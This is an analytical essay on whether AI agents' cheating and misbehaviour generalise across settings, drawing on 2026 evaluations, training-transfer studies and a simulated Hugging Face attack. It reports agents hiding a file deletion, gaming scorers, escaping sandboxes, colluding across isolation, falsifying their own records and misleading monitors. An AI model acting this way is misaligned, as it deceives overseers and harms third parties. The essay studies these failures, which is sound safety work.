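If cheating comes from a single tendency, a model that cheats a lot in one setting should cheat a lot in others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

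GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so we can infer something about a model's consistency across them only when the figure is very low or very high. Astra's 25 rates add up to 20%, so it can't have cheated in more than a fifth of the runs in any scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates add up to 1,570%, so it must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

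Neon's cheating rate averaged 8% across the 25 scenarios. It might have cheated 8% of the time in every scenario, or every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. These patterns would need very different fixes. Results for each scenario would show which is right, because a model that cheats 8% of the time everywhere should be caught at least once in eight or nine scenarios, even with only five runs of each.

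Anthropic's September assessment provides a better test because it put the same eight models through two kinds of simulation. One was a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution. The other was ordinary coding and data work that a model could finish only by crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
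|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between the two rankings is exactly zero. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the cybersecurity runs. Mythos 5, however, did badly on both tests, which fits the idea of a shared cause.

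Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate connection, and Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank models precisely. Part of the 33% may be an artefact, because Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation. Still, a company that looked only at these models' sandbox results would have learned very little about how they behaved in the cybersecurity exercise.

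OpenAI's Astra models also did better on some tests than on others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, with its cybersecurity filters off, took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came top in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have improved the model between versions, or the models may misbehave less often in ordinary tasks than in cybersecurity exercises.

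### Training in some settings and testing in others

Researchers can test whether good behaviour carries over by training it in some situations and measuring it in unfamiliar ones. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of rules against covert action, such as hiding a mistake from a user. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the experiments also showed that recognising a test makes models behave better, and the trained models recognised tests more often, so the improvement in real use could be smaller.

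Anthropic found a weaker effect for biased reasoning. Some of its training tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because staff found the resulting model more usable, but later called this a mistake. To measure the effect, it trained a version from the middle of training with a broader set of such tasks.

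Biased reasoning was scored from 1 (best) to 10 on 12 simulated scenarios. The midway version averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks averaged 2.8. The extra tasks roughly doubled the improvement. This was a single comparison, but scores have also improved in newer models. Opus 5's score fell from 4.4 early in its training to 1.7 at the end. Anthropic was not training against that particular test, because it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely at the time.

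The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested also found repairs that worked on unseen benchmarks. Together, these results make a very large k less plausible, at least for failures that come from a model's general tendencies.

A repair can still look more complete than it is. Leike reported a drop in agentic misalignment, with perfect scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, according to The Jerusalem Post. Those scores came from the original scenarios and did not reveal further failures that Anthropic later described in new ones, where agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them.

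Bad behaviour can carry over as well. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred good examples could reverse such damage. Both results suggest that very different behaviours share something inside the model.

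In a similar case in its September assessment, Anthropic simulated an attack that OpenAI agents had made in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight models in the table took part. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged cheating attacked in 38% of runs.

Instructions seem to carry over less well than training. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the system that ran the test, so checking only for web searches would have overestimated how much the instructions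 reduced cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a way to test whether a warning also stops cheats it doesn't mention, using coding tasks with planted cheats.

### Old failures among many agents

A fix that works in one setting can fail in a new one, even when the new setting brings no new kind of failure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. The agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record.

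Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Cheating also persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Developers may therefore need to hide rejected cheats from a team of agents as well as reject them.

The attack on Hugging Face is a better candidate for a new kind of failure. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents taking a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them, which is ordinary cheating. But some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to produce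 information for the others, and together they achieved things that none could have done alone. No test of a single agent could have shown this cooperation.

### Settings with no second attempt

Everything so far assumes that people see a failure, survive it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that he expects people to cope where this assumption holds, so if AI causes a catastrophe, the likely reason is that it did not hold. An AI's abilities might jump between one attempt and the next, a system might hide its faults, or people might not know what to check. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works, but nobody thinks to ask whether the design also makes it easy to build a bomb.

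In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book that Barak was answering, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares focus on the transition from a world where no AI is able to kill everyone to one where an AI is. They argue that engineers can develop their methods only before this transition, but the methods have to work the first time after it, because a failure would leave nobody to correct them. They compare this to a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't go and fix the probe after launch, and small mistakes have destroyed many probes.

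Those who expect gradual warning mostly accept that some mistakes would be irreversible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that people must get the first critical attempt right but can learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. Barak makes a similar argument when he predicts a long sequence of problems. The incidents of 2026, which Anthropic calls "valuable warning shots", give this view some support. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence of its actions, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

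Much of the disagreement is about how many recoverable failures come before an unrecoverable one with the same cause. Suppose a share s of a class's incidents do irreversible harm, and developers need to see n incidents before they repair the class. The chance that all n are recoverable is

(1 − s)ⁿ

Reward Hacking in the Wild rates 3.4% of its incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. If n is 20, developers have about an even chance of completing the repair in time when s is 3.4%, and a 99.8% chance when s is one in 10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that s isn't constant. The persistence that led OpenAI's model to publish a training method could be fatal in a system powerful enough to resist its developers, so s might be close to zero for years and then rise sharply.

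The warnings of 2026 were also harder to interpret than the optimistic view suggests. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January, but the company did not find it until August. It then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. In its first public account, in July, Anthropic had described the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on those statements.

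The same kind of writing misled one of its monitors. The monitor would have flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the attack, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own behaviour, because they wrongly expected the scoring system to check it.

A warning about a failure doesn't guarantee that developers will fix it, either. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, but about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was worse than its predecessors.

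Many ordinary settings contain small versions of the same problem. OpenAI quickly withdrew the training method that its model had published, but others had already copied it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. That did no harm. The malicious package from Mythos 5 was public for less than an hour, which was long enough for 15 systems to install it. Companies can sometimes leave time to correct a mistake, for example by holding an agent's payments for a day, but this helps only if somebody notices the mistake within that day.
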